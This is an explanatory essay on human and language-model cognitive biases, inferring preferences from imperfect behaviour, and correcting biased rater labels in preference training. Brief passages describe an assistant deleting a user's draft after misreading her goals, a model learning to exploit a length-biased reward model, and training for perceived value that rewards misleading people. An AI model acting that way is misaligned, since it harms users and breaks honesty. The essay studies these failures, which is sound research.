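A close match between human and machine errors doesn't show that the same process produces them. Even if people anchor to save effort, a model could give the same answers because, in human writing, a number is often followed by similar numbers. The model could also be making a reasonable guess, since a colleague who asks whether you intend to allocate more than 74% may know that amounts near 74% are normal.

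Researchers could test whether a model is imitating text or treating anchors as hints by giving it an anchor that obviously came from a random wheel. The anchor should have no effect on a model that treats anchors as hints, but it could still affect one that imitates text.

Payne's experiment is one case where models and people seem to give similar answers for different reasons. In several of his stories, models took risks much as people do, but this pattern disappeared when the models saw only the numbers. People still show it with plain amounts of money, as in Oprea's experiments, whereas the models apparently responded to the story. Models that calculated the average payoffs were no less affected by framing.

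Researchers can also look for causes inside a model. Huang and colleagues identified patterns of internal activity associated with several biases in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Suppressing these patterns reduced biased answers by 26–32%, so they probably help produce the biases. The experiment doesn't show why training created these patterns, or whether anything similar happens in people.

An unbiased answer can be just as hard to interpret. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that models tend to reproduce the most common word patterns in their training data. If most texts about Linda explain the conjunction fallacy, a model can give the right answer by repeating them and still make the same error about someone who isn't in that data.

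## Inferring what people want from imperfect choices

Different processes can produce the same answer, in people as well as in language models. This is a problem for any AI that has to infer people's preferences from their behavior.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's actions and looks for the rewards that would explain them. This requires an assumption about the planner, the procedure by which a person turns goals and beliefs into actions. The preference formula includes the assumption that people err only at random, so a program that relies on it can mistake systematic errors for goals.

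*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. But a program that assumes she overvalues short-term rewards might infer that she enjoys writing late at night. An assistant that acted on this inference might delete her draft so that she could keep writing.

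### One behavior, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume that an observer already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. Even then, the behavior is compatible with any goals, because for any set of rewards there is some planner that would produce exactly this behavior.

Suppose a man eats lunch at the same café every day. The obvious explanation is that he likes the café and chooses what he likes, but he might also hate it and always choose what he hates most. A perfect maximizer of a reward R and a perfect minimizer of −R act alike in every situation, so we couldn't tell which he is by watching him for longer or in more places. An AI that settled on the wrong explanation would try to give him the opposite of what he wants.

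Another odd explanation is that the man follows a fixed routine unrelated to his goals. Or his only goal might be to perform each action he in fact performs, which would make everything he does perfectly rational.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both planner and reward. Turning the maximizer into the minimizer takes little more than two minus signs, so the two explanations are almost equally simple. The explanations based on a fixed routine or on wanting every action need only a description of the man's behavior and a few extra lines of code. A realistic explanation probably needs more, because it must also specify which of his actions are errors and how large those errors are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point but don't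 prove it. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these. People must already share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

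### A choice between 3 now and 10 later

A small example shows how much the inference depends on the planner. A person can take a reward worth 3 now, or follow a path that gives nothing at the first step and a prize at the second. The observer thinks the prize is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 to this person, and then sees the person take the 3.

If choices follow the preference formula with β = 1, the observer's conclusion depends on how far ahead the person looks:

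| Assumed planner | Chance of taking the 3 if the prize is worth 10 | Chance of taking the 3 if the prize is worth 0 | Resulting probability that the person wants the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks two steps ahead | 0.1% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Looks one step ahead | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Either, with equal probability | 48% | 95% | 33% |

An observer who assumes the person plans fully becomes almost certain that they don't want the prize, while one who assumes they plan only one step ahead learns nothing about whether they want it, because on that assumption they never considered it.

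Later, the same person chooses between the 3 and the prize when both are one step away, and takes the prize. An observer who was unsure how far ahead the person plans now assigns a 91% probability to the person wanting the prize and 96% to their looking only one step ahead. This calculation assumes the person plans the same way both times.

An observer who was certain that the person planned two steps ahead puts the probability that the person wants the prize at only 2%, even after seeing them take it. This observer has to treat one of the two choices as a mistake. Taking a worthless prize instead of 3 is a smaller mistake than passing up 10 for 3, so the observer concludes that the person was wrong to take the prize.

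### How a budget narrows the possibilities

Resource rationality can supply some of the missing assumptions. It requires the planner to serve a range of goals as well as the person's cognitive limits allow. This rules out the perfect minimizer, because tossing a coin would serve the person's goals better and with less effort. It also rules out a routine that ignores goals, as long as the person can do any better within those limits. The remaining planners differ mainly in their limits, such as how many steps they look ahead, so the observer has much less to infer.

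Resource rationality doesn't rule out the possibility that a person's only goal is to take the actions they take, since they would achieve that goal however limited their time and computation. The observer therefore also has to restrict the possible goals, for example by assuming that the person wants objects or places whose value stays the same across situations.

Armstrong and Mindermann doubted this approach. They accept that resource rationality might explain many biases as good uses of limited computation in ancestral environments, and so help identify likely planners. But they think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. An observer can avoid the second objection by assuming that the planner suits the goals people have now, but an outdated habit, such as a strong appetite for sugar, may then look like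 a goal.

### Inferring goals and limits together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases at the same time. The bias it studies is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay of d counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

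In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and gives in to temptation. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An observer who assumes only random errors would find both routes puzzling.

Evans and colleagues then showed three episodes in which a person chose donuts twice and the café only once, after a detour like Beth's. Their program put the probability that the person preferred the café at 59%. Of 50 human judges, 54% agreed, but the margin of error was 7 points, so their answers are compatible with an even split. Agreement with human judges doesn't prove that an inference is correct, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard. They also assumed the form of the bias because psychologists had observed it in people, rather than deriving it from a budget.

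Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, attribute errors to limited search instead. They model a person who can examine only a limited number of possible situations before acting. On reaching that limit, the person follows the most promising partial plan found so far, then plans again. The observer doesn't know the limit, so considers many possible values.

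The program can therefore infer a goal from a failed plan. In one maze, a player who wants a blue gem uses up a key on the first door, not realizing that reaching the gem takes two more keys. The program still infers that the player wanted the blue gem, because a planner with limited search could easily make this mistake.

In a pilot study with eight people and ten routes, the program's guesses about the player's goal correlated at 0.89 with people's guesses. A method that assumes people make random errors reached only 0.51, partly because it treated walking back for a forgotten key as the correction of a slip. The program also worked fairly well on real people's behavior. After it had seen three quarters of each route taken by five human players, its best guess was right 79% of the time in mazes with three possible goals. In a word-building puzzle with five possible goals, it was right 73%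 of the time, though real people's goals don't come from such short lists.

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) treat the budget as the running time of a search procedure and infer it along with the goals. They consider a person who prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find, but goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one is harder to work out. The preference formula predicts no change, because the route to the orange star hasn't become any longer, but a limited search budget explains the switch.

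Trying every possible budget separately could take a lot of computation. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using procedures that can stop at any time and still give an answer, so a single long search also produces the answers that all the shorter searches would have given.

In simulated mazes, their method predicted 44% of actions correctly, compared with 20% for the method based on random errors. It also recovered the budgets almost perfectly, which suggests the remaining errors came from its estimates of the rewards. The goals were therefore hard to infer even with the right kind of planner and an accurate budget.

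The method gained much less on human data. Jacob and colleagues tested it on a game where one player describes a color and another has to pick it out. When they grouped players by skill, the method was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a model of random errors. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, it did slightly worse than that model. In chess, it predicted about 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for the best rival and 42.1% for a model without search. They also assumed that the chess players wanted to win, so they didn't test whether the method can find people's goals.

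### Learning the planner from data

All three methods assume the general form of the planner. Shah and colleagues asked whether a neural network could learn that form instead. They simulated people moving around a grid with rewards on seven squares. Some planned perfectly, some saw only nearby rewards, some discounted future rewards hyperbolically, and some misjudged their risk of slipping. Half of the simulated people also made random errors.

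The network learned how people turn rewards into actions, and the researchers then used it to infer rewards from behavior. To limit the ambiguity, they either gave the network some tasks with known rewards or first trained it to plan almost perfectly. They measured how much reward an AI would earn by acting on what it had inferred, as a percentage of the best possible. The averages below come from their results for the 12 kinds of simulated people:

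| Method | People without random errors | People with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumed near-perfect | 96% | 48% |
| Network, assumed perfect | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumed to err at random | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learned from a near-perfect start | 87% | 86% |
| Network, learned without that start | 3% | 3% |

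Learning the planner did better on average than assuming the wrong one. However, Shah and colleagues concluded that the harm from replacing an exact planner with a network outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. The table supports this conclusion only for people without random errors. For people who made random errors, learning the planner did far better than using the exact planner, which apparently allowed for almost no randomness.

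The last row shows this ambiguity. When the simulated people were perfect planners, the network without a near-perfect start correctly predicted 72% of their actions on new maps, compared with 64% for the network with that start. Yet the rewards inferred by the more accurate network were almost useless. An AI can therefore predict people's behavior better while understanding their goals much worse, so predictive accuracy alone is a poor test of whether it has learned what they want.

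### What a bias can reveal

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studied how much behavior reveals about people's goals when the observer already has a correct model of how they plan. The researchers simulated eight kinds of deviation from perfect planning, including random error, optimism and short-sightedness. With enough observations, seven of the eight revealed more than rational behavior did, at least at some strength, although the researchers had expected rational behavior to reveal the most.

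A perfect maximizer's choices show only which option it prefers. Under the preference formula, people make fewer random errors the more strongly they prefer one option, so their error rate also shows how strong the preference is.

Short-sighted planning can also reveal what a person wants. In a driving simulation with four possible goals, Chan and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the driver planned. A driver who looked seven steps ahead merged between the other cars whatever her goal was, so her behavior revealed almost nothing about it. A driver who looked three steps ahead also merged unless she cared a lot about speed, in which case she tried to pass and went off the road. Her behavior provided about half the information needed to identify her goal. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate tasks to robots.

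The benefit depends on the observer having the right model of how the person plans. When the simulated people had systematic biases and the observer assumed random errors, the inferences could be worse than making none. In the earlier choice between 3 and a prize, for example, the observer who assumed two-step planning went from 50% to 2% confidence that the person wanted the prize, when the person probably did want it. But a rough model of the bias was often good enough. An observer who knew the kind of bias but misjudged its strength usually did better than one who assumed random errors.

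Chan's team measured how much an observer could gain from the right planner, and their results are consistent with Shah's team's finding that learning one from data is difficult. A sensible compromise is to assume a planner that makes good use of a limited budget and learn only the budget. But the simulations don't show how well this would work with real people, whose biases may differ from one task to another.

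### When the right planner is still not enough

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that an observer who knows exactly how people are biased may still be unable to tell what is best for them. In its example, a person buys a gym membership, then goes home without exercising. Buying the membership is worth −1, exercising −16, and the later benefits 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, so a reward one step away counts for half its value and a reward two steps away for a third.

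Another person might simply enjoy buying memberships and get no benefit from exercise. The two would behave identically:

| | Wants the benefits of exercise | Enjoys buying memberships |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | −1 | +1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefits | +30 | 0 |
| How buying looks at the start | +1 | +1 |
| How exercising looks after buying | −1 | −1 |
| Undiscounted total from buying and exercising | +13 | 0 |
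| Undiscounted total from buying and going home | −1 | +1 |

Both people buy the membership because buying it seems worth 1, and both then go home because exercising seems worth −1. A helper that wants to maximize each person's undiscounted total should encourage the first person to exercise and leave the second alone. But it could never learn which person is which by watching them in this situation. Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs exist in a very wide range of environments. Similar pairs can arise when people look only a fixed number of steps ahead.

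Watching people in other situations can help us infer what they want. If offered the benefits of exercise without the exercise, someone who exercises for those benefits would accept eagerly, while someone who exercises for its own sake wouldn't care. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that observing someone in sufficiently different environments can let us infer rewards that remain useful in new ones, even if it doesn't determine those rewards completely. But variety alone cannot distinguish someone who maximizes a reward from someone who minimizes its negative.

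*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) uses a more realistic planner, a driver who can pay attention to only a few objects. The driver weighs how much an object matters for the plan against the effort of keeping it in mind. Someone from southern California might also have a habit of ignoring ice, because it has seldom mattered there. The observer infers the strength of such habits from how people drive.

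In one test, a simulated driver that habitually ignored ice drove over it between traffic cones. Banerjee and colleagues tried to explain this with standard inverse reinforcement learning by adding a reward for driving on ice. Even with the best-fitting reward, the predicted driving was more erratic than the real driving and mostly avoided one of the two ice patches the driver crossed. In this case, no reward of the kind they tried could correct for the method's wrong assumption about how the driver planned.

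Banerjee and colleagues' method recovered the habits of simulated drivers in scenes from real traffic, using the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving for each. It had more trouble detecting a habit of ignoring parked cars in a simpler driving world. Hitting a parked car was so harmful that drivers usually paid attention to them anyway, which hid the habit. The researchers also told the program what the drivers wanted, so they have shown that it can infer biases when it knows the goals, but not that it can infer both together.

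*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) addresses a weakness of earlier methods, their limited range of possible goals. To let robots learn tasks from a few demonstrations, it represents the demonstrator's intention as a short computer program, which can include subgoals and the order of steps, and evaluates each candidate program with a boundedly rational planner. A larger range of goals is more realistic but also gives the observer more ways to explain the same behavior.

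### Whether free constraints bring the ambiguity back

The criticism that researchers can choose limits to fit any behavior also applies to inferring what people want. An observer who may assume any limit could suppose that a person can carry out only the procedure they used. That procedure would then be the best one available for any goal, including the opposite of the real one, so the observer would again be unable to tell which goal the person has.

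Even if we allow only a few kinds of error, a choice can still be hard to interpret. The person who took the 3 may plan only one step ahead, may not have noticed the path, or may have believed it was blocked. They could have wanted the prize in all three cases, but each calls for different help. Someone who plans only one step ahead needs help with planning, while someone with a false belief only needs to be told that the path is open.

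The observer therefore needs evidence about the limits beyond the choices themselves. Chess provides some, because the time limit is known. Jacob and colleagues found that the budgets they inferred rose with the time allowed and with the strength of the player and the opponent. This suggests that the budgets measured something real, even though they hardly improved the predictions.

An observer can also show the person the whole path, much as economists check whether people understand their options before interpreting their choices. If the person now chooses the path, they probably wanted the prize all along and hadn't looked far enough ahead. If they still take the 3, the observer has much stronger evidence that they don't want the prize.

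Evidence about how people reach their decisions can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls her opponent Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is likely to win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better. She acts the same way in both cases, although her goals are opposite. An observer who knew whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's behavior could tell which goal she has, but would still need further assumptions to interpret her reasoning correctly.

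## Correcting or keeping human bias in training data

Someone trying to understand one person's choices can ask questions or show the options again, but a language model's developer usually has only a large file of comparisons from raters who are no longer available. If some of those labels reflect biases, the developer can use them as they are, help raters judge better, give suspect labels less weight, or rely less on human judgment.

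Using the labels as they are is often reasonable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for doing so: raters share an understanding of what they are judging, have stable views about it, and aren't led by the rating task to give distorted answers. Comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one probably meet these conditions. The remaining errors are then mostly random, so more labels average them out.

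The conditions can fail when careful judgment takes more effort than raters will give. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe raters who favor longer answers because they are tired or can't easily evaluate the content. This may be a sensible shortcut for the rater, since longer answers often contain more information. But a reward model trained on these labels gives high scores to length itself, and a language model optimized for those scores learns to write longer answers that are no more informative, which makes the shortcut unreliable.

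### More money, time and help for raters

If raters make errors to save effort, paying them more for accuracy should reduce the errors. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. They studied base-rate neglect, anchoring, reliance on intuition, and failure to think through what would follow in each possible case. The highest stakes were 100 times the usual ones, more than a month's income. Students took 40% longer to respond, but their performance improved very little or not at all. The highest stakes did not come close to removing the bias on any of the tasks.

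This result makes more sense if many people don't have a better procedure than if they know one and skip it to save effort. Someone who has never learned how to combine a base rate with new evidence can't do it by trying harder. Penalties for error didn't remove the bias in the earlier bus-departure experiment either. Developers should therefore not expect higher pay alone to produce unbiased labels.

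Tools may help more. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked raters to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The researchers also built an AI rater that searched the web, and measured its confidence by how often 50 attempts at the same sentence agreed. They then gave people the 280 sentences the AI rater was least confident about.

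| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people judging the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the evidence the AI rater had found | 91.3% |

On those 280 sentences, the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority judgment of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. People could therefore improve the combined result even though they were less accurate than the AI overall.

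Raters who saw the AI rater's evidence, reasoning and verdict did much better than unaided raters on the sentences it had judged correctly, but worse on those it had got wrong. When raters saw only the search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI rater was right and did not fall where it was wrong. Copying a verdict takes less effort than checking it, and Jain and colleagues cite research that explains such over-reliance as a rational trade-off. One remedy from the same literature is to make people decide before they see the advice.

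The benefit also disappeared as raters gained practice. In a later round, unaided individuals judged 82.7% of the full set correctly. Showing raters the evidence no longer helped with the difficult sentences, and showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate. Developers therefore have to keep testing whether the assistance they give raters still works.

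Each sentence in that experiment had a correct label, so the researchers could tell whether an intervention helped or did harm. That is much harder to tell with preferences. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that a single video about an AI agent's abilities significantly changed which behavior people preferred from it. Telling raters the truth about what an agent can do should make their labels more useful, but a developer could use the same method to steer raters toward the labels it wants.

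Developers can also check whether raters' working conditions bias their judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list time on task, breaks, workload and previously seen content as possible influences. A developer could measure the effect of fatigue by giving raters the same comparisons at the start and end of a shift.

### Lowering the weight of suspect labels

Horter and colleagues leave the raters alone and change how the reward model learns from them. In the usual preference formula, β is the same for every label. They use a language model as a judge to estimate the probability D that a label reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

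β = logistic(k(θ − D))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so β dropped abruptly, from about 0.9 for a label with D = 0.33 to about 0.1 for one with D = 0.47.

Suppose that three raters prefer the biased answer to a question and one prefers the correct answer. With β = 1 for all four labels, the best-fitting reward gap is

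r(correct) − r(biased) = ln(1/3) ≈ −1.10

so the biased answer gets the higher reward. Now let β be 0.9 for the correct label and 0.1 for each biased one. The best-fitting gap g is the point at which the two sides pull equally hard:

0.9 × logistic(−0.9g) = 3 × 0.1 × logistic(0.1g)

The solution is g ≈ +1.68, so the correct answer now gets the higher reward, although three raters out of four rejected it.

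The ranking reverses because labels on the same question get different values of β depending on which answer the rater chose. A single β never reverses the ranking. In general, the correct answer ranks higher if the number of correct labels times their β is greater than the number of biased labels times their β. In the example, these products are 0.9 and 0.3.

This also means β no longer describes how reliably a person chooses. At a gap of 1.68, the formula gives the correct answer an 82% chance of being chosen when β is 0.9, and the biased answer a 46% chance when β is 0.1. These add up to 128%, so they cannot be the probabilities of the two choices. The method is better understood as weighting labels by how much the developer trusts them.

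A further test on a smaller set of 205 questions supports this reading. Horter and colleagues made β depend only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, regardless of which answer the rater picked. The trained model was right 9.4% of the time, about the same as with a fixed β (9.9%). When β depended on the chosen answer, accuracy was 54.6%. The test portion had only 21 questions, but the difference matches what the arithmetic predicts.

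The main experiment, with about 29,000 questions, is the one in which ordinary preference training on mostly biased labels cut a model's accuracy from 42.4% to 1.8%. Adjusting β for bias raised accuracy for every mix of labels:

| Correct to biased labels | Accuracy with β = 1 | Accuracy with β adjusted for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

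Even with five biased labels for each correct one, the model was more accurate after training than before. Its score on a separate truthfulness test hardly changed.

These labels came from simulated raters, and real raters' biases may be harder for a judge to recognize. The gains also depended heavily on the judge, a small open model that identified the more biased of two answers 82.2% of the time. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points over a fixed β for the 21 biases on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time.

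Even this judge needed some human help. For each bias, the researchers checked the judge's scores against 20 labeled examples and reversed them if they were consistently wrong. A developer would need similar examples for every bias it wanted to correct, and could not correct a bias that nobody had thought to look for.

With a fixed β, the model was right less than 2% of the time, so a poor judge could hardly have made it worse. This weakens the case for Horter and colleagues taking some reassurance from the lack of further damage. In the worked example, a judge that mistook the correct answer for the biased one would move the gap from −1.10 to about −4.2. The risk is greater when most raters are already right, but none of the mixtures had a majority of correct labels.

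They also compared their method only with fixed and random values of β. Since the judge identified the better answer more often than the trained model did, a developer might do as well by training on the judge's verdicts and ignoring the raters. Reweighting is worthwhile if the human labels contain information the judge lacks. Real raters' labels probably do, but an experiment with simulated raters can't show that.

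### Labels with no preference behind them

Reweighting assumes that each rater has a true preference, which a bias may hide. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels reflect no preference. In surveys, people often answer questions they have no opinion on, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and give a different answer months later. A rater who has to score a routine greeting may do the same. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever seems important then.

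Raters can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Their labels can then conflict even if they would agree about which answer was more informative and which was more supportive. Neither rater is biased, so the remedy is to ask a clearer question.

To find unreliable labels, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some items in later sessions, rewording others and changing the order of the options. When they removed the least consistent raters from two existing data sets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would mostly have canceled out, so the inconsistent raters must have leaned in particular directions.

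The result doesn't prove that the remaining ratings are more accurate, because consistent raters may also differ from the others in their values. Repeating questions finds people who have no settled answer, but it misses stable biases, such as when someone commits the conjunction fallacy every time. A bias judge looks for these consistent errors.

### Training objectives modeled on human distortions

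While Horter and colleagues try to remove human biases from training, other researchers build them in. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses relative to a reference point and become less sensitive to further changes as the gains or losses grow. They prove that direct preference optimization and another popular training method already have a related structure, and they design a method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), that uses this structure deliberately.

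KTO doesn't need comparisons, only a mark for each output as desirable or undesirable. Let r be the logarithm of how many times more probable the output has become since training began, and let z₀ be the average of this quantity over the model's outputs, which serves as the reference point. The value of an output is

desirable: λ_D · logistic(c(r − z₀))

undesirable: λ_U · logistic(c(z₀ − r))

The constant c sets how quickly the curve flattens, and λ_D and λ_U set the weights of desirable and undesirable outputs. Training raises the total value by making desirable outputs more probable than the reference point and undesirable ones less probable.

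In models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as direct preference optimization (DPO) or better. In one comparison on the same data, KTO scored 53.5% on a set of mathematics problems and DPO scored 40.0%. Removing KTO's reference point lowered its score to 49.5%, and replacing its curve with a straight line lowered it to 42.0%.

KTO achieved this success without loss aversion, the most famous human bias in prospect theory. By default, its weights for desirable and undesirable outputs, λ_D and λ_U, are both 1. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave undesirable outputs twice the weight of desirable ones, close to the typical human figure of 2.25, the mathematics score fell to 47.0%, and the score on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. They suggest that loss aversion may still be useful where avoiding bad outputs matters most, as in preventing abusive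 language.

KTO also leaves out the way people distort probabilities, on the grounds that people never see a language model's probabilities. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, add this distortion. In prospect theory, a chance *a* of doing at least this well feels like

Ω(a) = a^γ / (a^γ + (1 − a)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.6, for example, people treat a 1% chance as about 6% and a 99% chance as about 91%. Liu and colleagues argue that training should use outputs about as often as people think the model would produce them, which means using extreme outputs more often than the model produces them.

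Liu and colleagues use this idea to explain why online training usually works better than offline training. In online training, the model keeps producing new answers and receiving scores for them. In offline training, it learns from a fixed set of answers, which takes less compute. They argue that online training comes closer to the human view of what the model can do. They also prove that clipping, a common technique that limits how far each training step can move the model, is a special case of their model of human distortion.

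Their own method makes two changes to offline training. It regularly replaces the reference model, which training uses to measure progress, with a recent copy of the model being trained. It also stops learning from any word fragment whose probability has risen or fallen by more than a factor of about 4.5 relative to the reference model. According to Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, answers from ordinary offline training beat GPT-4 Turbo's just over 15% of the time. With the two changes, they won about 25% of the time, roughly as often as with online training, and one version trained more than six times faster. On mathematics problems, the method matched online training while collecting new answers 64 times less often.

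These results are better evidence for the method than for the psychology behind it. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, which concerns the reference point rather than the distortion of probabilities. Clipping was needed to close the rest of the gap, but engineers had introduced it years earlier to keep training stable. The method also helped with mathematics, where a program checks the answers, so human perception of probability does not affect the score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed, without measuring it, that people distort a language model's probabilities the way they distort the odds of winning money.

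### Whether the two results conflict

The two lines of research mostly address different problems. Horter and colleagues change how much the developer trusts a label that seems to favor the wrong answer, while KTO and its successor accept the labels as given and change how strongly each example affects the model. A developer can therefore use a training objective with a human-like curve and still want "bank teller" labeled as the correct answer in the Linda problem.

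Such an objective also does not correct biased labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when raters disagree about two outputs, KTO with its default settings makes the majority's choice relatively more probable. They present this as an advantage, because direct preference optimization can favor the minority's choice if the starting model favored it strongly enough. But when three out of four raters share a bias, the same property moves the model toward the biased answer.

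KTO gives some protection against mislabeled examples because it nearly ignores outputs far out on the flat part of the value curve. When c(r − z₀) is 5 or −5, an example has less than 3% of the effect on the model that it would have at 0. If a few raters mark a terrible answer as desirable, the model soon stops learning from those marks. But if most raters are wrong, the model moves toward their answer and may come to ignore the correct labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn more generally that KTO can skip examples that are difficult but necessary.

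In principle, a developer could combine the approaches by weighting each example in KTO according to how likely it is to reflect a bias. A disagreement about the aim of training would remain. Liu and colleagues want to maximize the perceived value of a model's outputs, while Horter and colleagues want to recover what people would prefer without the bias. These aims differ whenever an answer seems better than it is, and training for perceived value would then reward the model for misleading people.

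### Learning less from human judgment

The remaining option is to use fewer human judgments. If a program can check the answer, a developer can reward the model for being correct, as is common in mathematics and coding. This would also work for the Linda problem, where a program can check that the model never gives "feminist bank teller" a higher probability than "bank teller".

In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue generally for moving from empirical alignment, which fits an AI to observed human behavior, toward prescriptive alignment, which fits it to principles stated in advance. They object mainly to empirical alignment during training, because its biases then mix with everything else in the model and are difficult to remove.

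Part of their argument comes from survey research. The people who agree to rate answers may differ from the people who will use the AI. Some raters tend to agree with whatever they read, and some favor the first or last option. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't remove these biases. Earlier AI answers may also change people's judgments by serving as anchors, so a developer may partly be measuring the effects of its own product.

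Violations of the transitivity axiom are a good example of a bias to correct. People generally accept the axiom but often break it when they face many options. An AI that copied their choices would imitate their failure to keep track of the options instead of serving their interests. Rodemann and colleagues recommend a procedure that fills in whatever follows from a person's earlier answers. Once someone has ranked A above B and B above C, the procedure records A above C without asking.

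This procedure guarantees consistent answers, but not correct ones. If the person really likes C best and ranked B above C by mistake, the procedure ranks A above C without having the person compare them, which might have revealed the mistake. It would be safer to ask some of the redundant questions and show people any contradictions.

Rodemann and colleagues also compare two ways of choosing each next word from the same language model. The first scored higher on similarity to human writing (87% against 83%), and the second on a measure combining coherence and variety (90% against 82%). Human evaluators found the second more coherent 66% of the time. So the text that most resembles human writing is not necessarily the text people like best.

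But the evidence that the second method was better consists of observed human preferences. The comparison is therefore evidence against imitating what people write, but not against learning from what they prefer, which preference training already does.

Rodemann and colleagues also present two opposing views. Defenders of empirical alignment point out that it works: InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, performed better than larger models at lower cost. Others would give up alignment entirely when the goal is scientific discovery, because any fitting to human views may hide what people haven't noticed. Their example is the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games and surpassed a version that had learned from them. However, Go has an exact rule for who wins, and most chatbot requests have no similar rule.

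Principles also have to come from people, and they are useful for training only where people agree on them. Almost everyone accepts transitivity. The independence axiom is more controversial, since some people who understand the Allais paradox stand by choices that violate it. A developer who imposed that axiom would settle a disputed question for every user.

A developer might instead accept flawed labels and hope that a capable model will learn what the raters meant rather than their errors. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss this possibility but note that nobody has a good theory of how to make it happen reliably. The 1.8% accuracy in Horter's experiment suggests that it would be unwise to count on it when most labels share an error.

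### The charge of paternalism

When a developer gives a label less weight because a language model classifies it as biased, the developer overrules the person who gave it. Horter and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They respond that they reinterpret people's preferences only where a long record of psychological experiments shows that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts may be useful to people but should not be built into a model without scrutiny, because its users may accept its answers without much question.

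The first answer is convincing for the Linda problem, where most people who see the argument accept that they were wrong, but it is less convincing for other biases. The benchmark includes loss aversion, and psychologists and economists still disagree about how much of it is error. The "correct" option in that experiment was the one scored as least biased on the benchmark, which for some questions may only reflect different tastes. Each label also comes from a language model rather than from the experiments, and for 5 of the 29 biases the model's judgments were not reliably better than chance.

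The second answer is stronger. A paid rater who compares two answers to a stranger's question is giving evidence about which is better, and discounting poor evidence doesn't deprive her of anything. The case is different when people say what they want for themselves. Jain and colleagues claim that people are, by definition, more accurate than any AI about human preferences. That goes too far if it covers every choice, since people can misjudge which option will give them what they want, but the burden of proof is still on whoever wants to overrule them.

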